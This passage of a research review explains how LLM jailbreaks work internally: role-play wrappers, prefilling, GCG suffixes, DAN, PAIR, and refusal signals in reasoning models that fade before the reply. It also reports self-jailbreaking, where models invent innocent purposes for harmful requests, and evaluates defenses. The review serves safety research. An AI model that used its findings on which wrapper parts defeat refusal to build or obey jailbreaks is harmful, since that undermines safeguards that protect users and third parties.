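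*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied the approach to 30 pairs of prompts, comparing the graphs with and without an attack. The more an attack rerouted the paths through the graph, the more likely it was to succeed, with a correlation of 0.46, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. This correlation covered only the first six layers. It weakened when the researchers included the first sixteen, which they attribute to the replacement model being less faithful in the deeper layers.

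## Requests recognised as harmful but not refused

Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer the hidden-word jailbreak because it hadn't yet represented the request as harmful. Many other jailbreaks state the request openly, but give the model a role to play, argue that it should help, or set the request inside a report or a story. If the model recognises the harm in such a prompt and answers anyway, something must go wrong between recognition and refusal.

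Researchers have to measure recognition and refusal separately to find out what goes wrong. They can't use the refusal direction alone for this, because Arditi and colleagues computed it from harmful requests, which chat models usually both recognise as harmful and refuse.

### Two readings from one prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the template that follows it. They had noticed that removing the template tokens after a request could make a model stop refusing it, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

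At each position, they located the cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster for harmless requests that it answered. Harm and refusal go together in both clusters, so they used the model's mistakes to tell the two apart. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, each kind of mistake was closer to the opposite cluster. Activations at the end of the request are therefore grouped by whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the template by whether the model is about to refuse.

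The harm direction is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to harmless requests makes models refuse them, so refusal rates alone can't show that the two directions do different things.

### The reply-inversion test

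Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test to separate recognising harm from refusing. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm should then lead the model to answer "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should lead it to answer "No".

With harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

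The results for the harm direction are good evidence that it affects the model's judgment, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would have pushed the answer towards "No". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. In an example from the conference slides of Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a plainly dangerous request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This is very unlikely to have made the request look harmless to the model, so the refusal direction probably promotes negative words in general. If so, it could also have made harmless requests look harmful without changing the answer, because the push towards "No" would hide the change.

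Zhao and colleagues then took both readings on prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or jailbreak templates. The refusal reading was low overall, but the harm reading stayed high for some prompts. Latent Guard, a classifier based on the harm reading, classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harm reading largely unchanged.

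The suppression account predicts this pattern, in which the model represents the harm but has a weak refusal signal when the reply begins. However, these readings are correlational and don't show how the attack text weakens the signal.

### What role-play changes before the reply

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They took 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, keeping its topic and grammatical form. They put both versions in four role-play wrappers that cast the model as a professional with a report to write. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but an average of 0% to 10.4% of the wrapped ones.

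To see what happened to the harm signal, the researchers subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Let $r$ be this difference for plain requests and $\delta$ the difference inside a wrapper. The share of the original difference that survives is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means role-play left the difference at full strength, and 0 means none of the difference remained along the original direction. The table gives the range over the three models that still refused some wrapped requests. "Start of reply" means the template tokens just before the model's first word.

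| Test set | At the request, model stopped refusing | At the start of the reply, model stopped refusing | At the start of the reply, model still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

So the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but little of that difference remained where the reply began. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. The high values at the request are partly expected, because part of each wrapper comes after the request and can't affect the activations there.

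The last column shows that even when the model still refused, the difference at the start of the reply had lost 60% to 74% of its strength. A model can therefore lose most of this difference and still refuse, and the models that complied had lost only somewhat more. Some of the groups of refused requests were also very small. With one wrapper, Llama still refused only four of the 457 AdvBench requests in the comparison.

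The plain prompts also included a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message probably isn't the main cause.

### Parts that work together

Chowdhury and colleagues also split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested every combination on 457 requests. The table averages the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

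| Parts present | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Adding a role-play scenario on its own raised the rate of harmful answers by about 5 percentage points, but adding it to a prompt that already had the closing instructions raised the rate by about 39 points. Testing each part only on its own would have made role-play seem to hardly matter.

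The parts of the jailbreak seem to reinforce each other. Adding their separate effects in log-odds predicts only about 35% harmful answers for the scenario with the closing instructions, roughly half the measured rate. That prediction already allows for each part having a larger effect when the model is close to complying, but averaging over easy and hard requests could explain some of the gap.

### Restoring the lost signal

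In the restoration experiment, the researchers added the missing difference back at the start of the reply, before the model had written anything:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(r - \delta).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this returns the average difference between harmful and harmless requests to its normal size. At the best settings, the models refused every request that role-play had made them answer. Removing or reversing the same difference in plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

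This is close to the restoration test for the suppression account. However, the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ up to 2 in Llama and 3 in Gemma, so the perfect score may have required a stronger signal than normal. They also computed the correction from the same requests they tested it on, and they treat the experiment as exploratory.

A second set of edits, which used separate requests, undid the average effect of one part of the wrapper. With no persona in the prompt, undoing the scenario's effect cut harmful answers by 54.5 percentage points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. But these edits were two to four times the size of the measured effect. Much of what they did was make the model more likely to refuse any request, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

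The most convincing intervention copied activations instead of adding a scaled vector. Chowdhury and colleagues ran Llama on the same request with and without the scenario, then copied the outputs of selected components from the run without the scenario into the run with it. They didn't have to choose a scaling strength, because the copied outputs were ones the model had produced for the same request.

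| Component whose output they replaced | Part of the wrapper it undoes | Change in harmful answers | Change when copied the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attention heads in layer 15 | Scenario | −56.2 points | +20.5 points |
| The MLP in layer 10 | Closing instructions | −33.3 points | +10.9 points |
| Three attention heads in layer 12 | Closing instructions | −29.5 points | +1.2 points |

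Random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Role-play therefore depends heavily on a few components in this model, although copying their role-play outputs into the other prompt has a much smaller effect. The components may need the rest of the wrapper to have their full effect. The researchers had already used 230 of the 258 test requests in earlier analyses.

It is less clear what these components do. The scenario heads might respond to whether the model has to act something out or only analyse it. Copying their outputs from an "act out" prompt into an "analyse" prompt lowered harmful answers by 44 to 59 points, but copying between two wordings of "analyse" also changed the results.

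The researchers found components through which role-play changes the outcome, but they didn't find the ones that normally connect harm recognition to refusal. For instance, holding the layer 12 heads at their role-play values didn't weaken the effect of replacing the MLP's output. They also didn't show that the replacements work by strengthening the harm signal at the start of the reply.

Every edit came before the first word of the reply, when the model had no answer to continue, yet the edits still determined much of what followed. This timing favors the suppression account for the start of these jailbreaks. Priming may still contribute, because the closing instructions include a cue for the answer and, used alone, were the most effective part of the wrapper.

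### Different attacks, different readings

Role-play affects models differently from other ways of rewriting a prompt. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR rephrases the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task.

They computed the harm and refusal directions at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They computed a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the reply. In this pair, the harm direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. The table shows measurements at layer 27 for successful attacks on Llama.

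| Attack | Harm reading before the reply | Refusal reading before the reply | Both readings during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Weak to moderate |

DAN looks like an example of the suppression that Zhao and colleagues described. CodeAttack looks more like a case of unrecognised harm, because its prompt was close to harmless prompts on both readings.

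PAIR fits neither explanation well. Rephrasing seems to have disguised the harm, perhaps because the new version resembles educational material, as Chua and colleagues suggest. But the model complied despite a high refusal reading. In Qwen, both DAN and PAIR left moderate to high readings of harm and refusal. The paper describes all three attacks as suppressing one direction or both, but the readings in these cases don't clearly show that.

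One possible explanation is that a refusal signal can be present without influencing the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* proposes that the successful attacks in its 30 pairs of prompts left safety features active but bypassed them. Suppression of those features didn't significantly predict whether an attack succeeded, though with only 30 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Bypassing refusal would also fit Yin and colleagues' finding that attacks only partly suppress it.

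Another possibility is that layer 27 is a poor place to look. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so layer 27 is in the last fifth, which Arditi and colleagues left out of their search as too close to the output. But Chua and colleagues report that the differences between attacks hold over a wide band of layers.

### Recognition that comes too late

DAN and PAIR each lowered one of the two signals before the reply, but both signals were strong while the model wrote the harmful answer. The model seemed to recognise that the answer was harmful but wrote it anyway. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal returned too late to change the answer, because the prompt had already committed the model to it. They developed a training method, also called HARC, to tie recognition and refusal together both before and during the reply.

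The toy calculation shows how a refusal signal could return in full without making compliance less likely. Suppose a persona lowers the pull to refuse, $r$, from 4 to −1, while the pull to continue, $c$, stays at 1. The log-odds of compliance are $1 - (-1) = 2$, so the model starts to answer about 88% of the time. A few sentences later, $r$ is back at 4, but the text already in the reply has raised $c$ to 6. The log-odds are still 2, so the model is likely to continue.

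Both stages matter in this example. Without the early suppression, the model would have refused about 95% of the time and had no harmful answer to continue. Once it had started answering, the recovered signal would have brought compliance back down to 5% if the text it had already written had not influenced what it wrote next.

Evidence from other attacks is consistent with the second stage. When Kwon added the harm direction to a prefilled reply, it had nearly all its effect early on and little later. Haiku also kept listing items while its refusal features were active, although it started for a different reason and stopped at the end of the sentence.

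The evidence for late recovery is weaker. Chua and colleagues didn't intervene on the signals that returned, so a high reading may only mean that the model represents its own text as harmful, with little effect on the next word. They also measured each attack's signal at the token where it peaked, which biases the result toward finding a recovery and doesn't show how late it came. In Qwen, the two directions computed from the reply had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, so a rise in one would largely appear as a rise in the other.

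The two-stage explanation makes testable predictions. Restoring the refusal signal to its normal level should stop a DAN attack if done before the reply begins, but have much less effect several sentences in. Blocking attention to the answer written so far should make the recovered signal effective again. If restoring the signal late worked just as well as restoring it early, the existing text couldn't be what keeps the answer going.

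### One mechanism or several

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) make the case for a shared mechanism in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests and tested seven chat models. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average activation at the end of the prompt with the jailbreak minus the average without it. They then subtracted this vector at every token while the model processed successful jailbreaks, including those of other types.

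The table shows how many of those attacks still succeeded. The middle column uses the same vectors without the part that lies along the harm direction.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harm direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
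| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

A vector from one jailbreak stopped nearly all the others in most models, even when one was a gibberish suffix and the other was ordinary language. Much of the effect came from the harm direction, except in MPT. (The paper gives identical middle figures and standard deviations for the last two Llama models, which may be a copying error.)

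Reduced recognition of harm can't fully explain why jailbreaks work, because larger reductions didn't reliably come with higher success rates. A jailbreak that buries the request among distractions reduced measured recognition of harm the most, but it wasn't the most successful. In Qwen, a persona jailbreak succeeded about 96% of the time with a fairly small reduction.

Jailbreaks that respond to the same intervention don't necessarily have the same cause. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the model back towards its state on a plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. A strong enough push towards refusal would also stop a model that had been primed to answer. The intervention was also fairly imprecise, lowering Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 points.

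Two further results make a common component more plausible. Adding jailbreak vectors to ordinary harmful requests produced jailbreaks much more often than adding a random vector did. A vector for translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, was much less similar to the others, so changing a request's wording isn't enough to produce the similarity.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) provide the main opposing evidence in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. In an earlier version of the paper, the probes were accurate on attack methods included in their training but poor on those left out. They conclude that different methods exploit different nonlinear features.

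That conclusion may also be too strong. A probe can learn whatever separates successes from failures within the attacks it was trained on, such as a style of role-play, even if whether the model refuses depends on something more general. Poor transfer would then reflect what the probe learned. The two findings are compatible if attacks differ in how they affect the early layers but mostly end up weakening the same refusal signal.

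Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, avoided averaging over attacks and looked for the fewest changes that would make one particular jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, compares a jailbreak with the plain request that the model refuses. For each token $i$ and each sparse-autoencoder direction $v$, it estimates how much patching would change the divergence between the two predictions for the first word:

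$$d(i, v) = \big[\nabla_{h_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, p_{\text{jailbreak}}) \cdot v\big]\,\big[(h_{\text{plain}} - h_i) \cdot v\big].$$

The first factor is how quickly the divergence changes along $v$, and the second is how far the plain request's activation lies in that direction. If the factors are −0.5 and 4, the patch should reduce the divergence by about 2. LOCA applies the best patch, then recalculates and repeats.

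In Llama-3.1-8B, the method needed about six patches on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. The patches in early layers were mostly on the user's prompt, and those in middle layers were more often on the template tokens. This matches the division that Zhao and colleagues found between the request and the template, and fits the idea that varied early changes feed into a common later signal.

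A single label can be too simple even for one prompt. An AutoDAN jailbreak got Llama to help someone acquire firearms illegally by using a persona with special developer privileges. Two patches in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the template, and the other weakened a feature for harmless programming questions at a punctuation mark in the prompt. The attack seems to have both suppressed a response to harm and made the request look ordinary.

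Kumar and Ahuja's explanation is harder to interpret in layer 3, where the last of five patches made the model refuse by strengthening a feature for harmless questions. They suspect they misread that feature. They also measure refusal mainly by whether the first word of the reply matches the one the model gives to the plain request, and they found cases where this measure failed. The patches can therefore identify what changes the opening of a reply more reliably than what would keep the model refusing afterwards.

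## Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before its answer to the user, and a marker separates the two. The first words of the answer are therefore no longer the first words the model generates.

Both accounts make new predictions about models that reason before they answer. Under the priming account, the reasoning becomes part of the text that the reply continues, so reasoning that has begun to plan a harmful answer should lead to one, and reasoning that has begun to object should lead to a refusal. Under the suppression account, a refusal signal could be present throughout the reasoning and still disappear before the reply.

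### Attack success with reasoning on and off

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, tested nine models under four jailbreak methods and counted a reply as harmful only if three judge models agreed. Attacks nearly always succeeded more often with reasoning on. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found the same effect for harmful requests made without a jailbreak. The table covers Qwen3 models, which let users turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

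| Model | Prompt | Study | Harmful replies, reasoning off | Harmful replies, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Plain request | Yan and colleagues | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain request | Yan and colleagues | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain request | Yan and colleagues | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | GCG suffix | Yang | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | AutoDAN | Yang | 22.9% | 40.2% |
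| Qwen3-1.7B | One answered example first | Yang | 75.6% | 55.2% |

(Yang gives almost identical AutoDAN figures for these models on two different test sets, which may be a copying error.)

Some of Yang's larger gaps are harder to interpret. DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning small Llama and Qwen models on reasoning from its much larger R1. The distilled models' reasoning can't be turned off, so Yang compared them with ordinary instruct models. GCG succeeded on 0.2% of AdvBench requests against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 39.0% against the distilled Llama-8B, but the distilled model also had no documented safety training of its own.

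In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models on harmful and harmless requests. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Three models became more willing to answer both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B became less willing to answer either. Reasoning seems to change how readily these models answer more than how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

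### A refusal signal that drops before the reply

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal score through the reasoning. The score is a probe's estimate of the probability of refusal, given the activation $h_j$ at position $j$:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(w^{\top} h_j + b).$$

In models that often answered harmful requests, including the distilled ones, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models from the same families. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. In Phi-4 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, which were safer, the score fell little or not at all.

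This is what the suppression account predicts, provided the probe measures refusal. The probe's refusal examples came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chat, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. A high score during the reasoning could then mean that the model still represents the harm but has no settled tendency to refuse.

Yan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-4B make this more plausible. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones and, within a harmful set, refused requests with answered ones. Harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart throughout the reasoning, but the readings for refused and answered requests overlapped. With reasoning off, refused and answered requests separated clearly at the empty space between the reasoning markers.

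Even so, the drop needs an explanation, because safer models process the same kind of template without it. Yin, Leong and colleagues looked for one in the attention heads, and passed each head's contribution at the template through the probe on its own:

$$s_{i,h} = w^{\top} \Delta h_{i,h} + b.$$

A small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Ablating 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%, compared with about 32% on JailbreakBench for the two smaller distilled models. Ablating 10% of them more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers didn't generate replies at that level because removing so many heads can make the output collapse.

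They call these refusal suppression heads, but the heads may instead carry a plan for a harmful answer from the reasoning to the template. Heads that did this would also lower the refusal score, and deleting them would also prevent harmful answers. The continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found in models without reasoning are ambiguous in the same way.

The content of the reasoning seems to contribute to the drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing template early, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. If the template alone caused the drop, shortening the reasoning should have made little difference.

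They also used the size of the drop to choose training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, lowered attack success on JailbreakBench to 5.0% and 3.0% in the two distilled models. Using all the examples lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%. It is unclear how much the selection mattered, since other work has repaired a reasoning model with only 50 safety examples.

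### A drop at the start of the reasoning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the refusal signal weakened at a different point. They compared three distilled models with instruct models from the same families. The signals were fairly similar while the models read a harmful request, but at the first generated token the distilled models' signals dropped while those of the instruct models stayed high.

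Part of this gap is probably due to format. The instruct model is about to write a refusal, whereas the distilled model almost always begins its reasoning with a word like "Okay", even when it later refuses. The size of the drop also doesn't match the models' safety very well. Relative to overall signal strength, the gap widened by 189% in the 8B pair and 20% in the 7B pair, yet the 7B distilled model answered a larger share of harmful requests (49.2%, against 37.4% for the 8B distilled model).

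Intervening at that token had large effects. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word lowered the rates to 20.1% in the 7B model and 4.5% in the 8B model. Adding the refusal direction at the same token instead lowered them to 15.0% and 7.4%. Forcing the word resembles priming the model to refuse, while adding the direction resembles restoring a suppressed signal. Both worked similarly well, so the results don't favor either account.

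Both drops could be real. The refusal signal might fall as the model begins its reasoning, recover while it discusses the request, and fall again before it replies. But the studies used different vectors to measure refusal, so their curves can't simply be joined.

### Reasoning as text to continue

Ri and colleagues tested how much a model's early reasoning constrains the rest. They kept the first 20% of a chain of thought, sampled several continuations, and measured the variation in outcomes as

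$$4q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of continuations that end in refusal. A model that refuses half the time scores 1, and one that refuses 95% of the time scores 0.19. The average was already below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further as they kept more of the reasoning. Most changes of mind in the text had no significant effect on the final reply.

The outcome may be largely settled even earlier. A probe at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse or comply, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the identity of that token barely predicted it. This favors explanations in which the jailbreak takes effect as the model reads the prompt, though it doesn't show that the signal the probe detects causes the outcome.

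Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that for some prompts, whether the model refused depended on its reasoning. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain. Fixing the chain greatly reduced the variation in replies. This is unsurprising, since a complete chain often contains the conclusion, so they also regenerated the reasoning from successive sentences in the chain.

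In the distilled Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome for prompts whose outcome varied. In one case, two openings with nearly the same meaning produced average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety policies, the outcome developed more gradually.

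These results support the priming prediction better than the probe does, because the request stayed the same and only the reasoning changed. They also show that shallow alignment can move from the start of the reply to the start of the reasoning. But the researchers chose prompts where different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, so the results provide little evidence about requests that a model always refuses.

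Safety-related openings have the opposite effect. When Yang began the reasoning with a commitment to check the request and refuse if it was unsafe, AutoDAN's success on Qwen3-8B fell from 40.2% to zero. Such openings can also make models refuse more harmless requests. When Ri and colleagues tried a similar one on Olmo-3-7B-Think, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

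### Changing the signal and the text separately

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, come closest to separating the two accounts. They took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama-8B refused and steered the model away from refusal using a direction computed at the end of the prompt. They then varied the reasoning independently of the steering.

| Steering while the model replies | Reasoning | Complied |
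|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Written under steering | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, the model still refused 61% of the requests despite steering, so the reasoning can help sustain a refusal when the internal signal is weaker. In the last row, steering no longer suppressed the signal directly, but the altered reasoning still led the model to comply about half the time. Both results fit the priming prediction that the reply continues the reasoning, whether that reasoning favors refusing or complying.

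The altered reasoning doesn't fully explain the compliance, however, because the same text led to compliance much more often with steering than without it. Steering raises the log-odds of compliance by about 2.8, and the altered reasoning raises them by about 3.2. If the two effects simply add up, the model should comply with about 4% of the requests when neither is present, close to the measured 0%. So steering and the altered reasoning seem to matter about equally here, and the results can be explained without a special interaction between them. This is a rough calculation from one model, and the figure for each condition comes from its best layer.

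The reasoning may also explain why deleting the refusal direction is less reliable in these models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that deleting it raised harmful compliance in all four models they tested, including GPT-OSS-20B, where Reblitz-Richardson had found no usable direction. But the deletion typically lowered the models' performance on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so refusal is harder to separate from other abilities in these models than in ordinary chat models.

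The reasoning text can also change how the model internally represents the harmfulness of a request. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that complied with harmful requests after further training on mathematics or code, with no attack in the prompt. These models often wrote that a request was harmful, then added an innocent purpose the user had not mentioned. In s1.1-7B, the internal signal for harm was weaker and the signal for compliance stronger when such sentences appeared. Restoring the harm signal brought refusals back.

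This resembles cases where the model fails to recognise harm, except that here it recognises the harm at first and its own reasoning then weakens that recognition. Neither priming nor suppression describes this very well on its own. The model continues from its own excuse, as in priming, but the excuse seems to work partly by changing the assessment of harm that refusal depends on.

### Making the decision explicit

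*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the influence of early text as a defense. Its models write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards a decision that matches the known nature of the conversation, as long as a reply follows it.

The table shows results for attacks spread over several turns of conversation. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

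| Model | Version | Safe replies under attack | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New format only | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New format and training | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | New format only | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | New format and training | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Ma and colleagues measured the divergence between their trained model and the untrained model using the same format, as Qi and colleagues had done to study shallow alignment. The divergence spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked near the decision, and then faded. They conclude that the effect of training had moved from the opening of a refusal to the assessment and decision.

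The measurement supports this only indirectly. To compare the models on identical text, the researchers scored them on replies from the original model. Those replies contain no assessment or decision, so the peak falls where a decision would usually appear, not on an actual one.

Overwriting the decision is a better test. The researchers replaced the model's assessment and decision with a standard version ending in the label they wanted, and let the model write only the reply. The untrained models gave safe replies every time when the forced decision was to refuse, but were far less safe when it was to comply. An untrained model therefore continues from whichever decision is written, as the priming account predicts.

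The trained models followed a forced decision to comply much less closely. One version of Llama stayed about as safe as when it made its own decision. Training must have changed how the model writes the reply as well as which label it chooses, so the model kept some tendency to refuse even after a forced decision to comply.

Forcing a model to decide to refuse gave limited protection when the researchers also forced the start of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a few harmful tokens removed most of the benefit. The trained Llama resisted short openings and weakened gradually as they got longer, but training helped Qwen3 only slightly. Text at the start of the reply can apparently outweigh an explicit refusal just before it. Struppek and colleagues found the reverse in some reasoning models, which refused in the reply after an attacker had forced a harmful start to their reasoning.

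### Predictions that still need a test

Researchers have tested the priming prediction directly in both directions by changing the reasoning or the decision, and the reply changed accordingly. They haven't established how the text has this effect. It would help to repeat Kwon's knockout on the reasoning, in both a safety-trained model and a comparable model without safety training.

The evidence for suppression, a drop in the refusal signal before the reply, is mostly observational, and ablating attention heads doesn't return the signal to a known normal level. A stricter test would keep the reasoning fixed and raise the signal in the closing template only to its level just before the drop. It would also need a probe trained to distinguish harmful requests the model refused from those it answered, so that a high score couldn't simply reflect harmful subject matter.

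Much of this evidence comes from small distilled models answering plain harmful requests, so it better explains why weakly aligned reasoning fails than what a jailbreak does to a well-trained reasoning model. The two may have different causes. In *First Token Matters*, a learned token at the start of the reasoning cut the distilled Llama-8B's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 37.3% to 2.2%, but it cut GCG's success rate only from 62.0% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that strong jailbreaks act earlier, by changing how harmful the request seems to the model before reasoning begins.

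## What each explanation predicts for defenses

If jailbreaks work mainly by priming, developers should stop users from writing part of the model's reply, train the model to recover partway through a harmful answer, or check the reply as the model generates it. Recovery training should help against most jailbreaks if priming is the main cause, because nearly all of them would then end with the model continuing an answer it has started. If jailbreaks work mainly by suppression, developers should make the refusal signal harder to remove, or detect harmful requests from the prompt and block them without relying on the model to refuse. Recovery training should then help less, because a prompt that has weakened refusal could keep it weak for the whole reply.

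The unrecognised-harm explanation predicts that defenses that check the prompt will miss disguised requests. Strengthening refusal shouldn't help much either, since the model doesn't represent these requests as harmful. Checking the reply could still work if the reply is recognisably harmful.

### Blocking prefilling

The simplest defense against priming is to stop accepting text for the model's turn. Anthropic used to encourage supplying such text, which is called prefilling, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a format and keeping Claude in character. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview were the first to return an error when the last turn contains a partial reply. Earlier models still accept prefilling.

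Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefilling unnecessary, so the change isn't evidence that the company accepts the priming account. But the same page says people also used prefilling to avoid unnecessary refusals, which depended on prefilling making commercial models more compliant. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests when its response was forced to begin with 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

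Blocking prefilling should do little to stop other attacks. A user can still ask the model to begin its answer agreeably, and many-shot jailbreaking primes the answer with examples in the prompt.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tested what happens if safety training reaches further into the reply. They built 256 examples that each contained a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's chat version to write the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, by minimising

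$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

$k$ was 0 half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. They also trained the model to reproduce its original answers to harmless instructions, to preserve its other abilities. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
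| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Recovery training stopped more than 90% of successful prefilling attacks but only 50% to 71% of successful suffix attacks. This fits the evidence that suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening. But the prefilling test is closer to the training data, because it uses the same kind of interrupted answer and stays within the 100 tokens that training covered.

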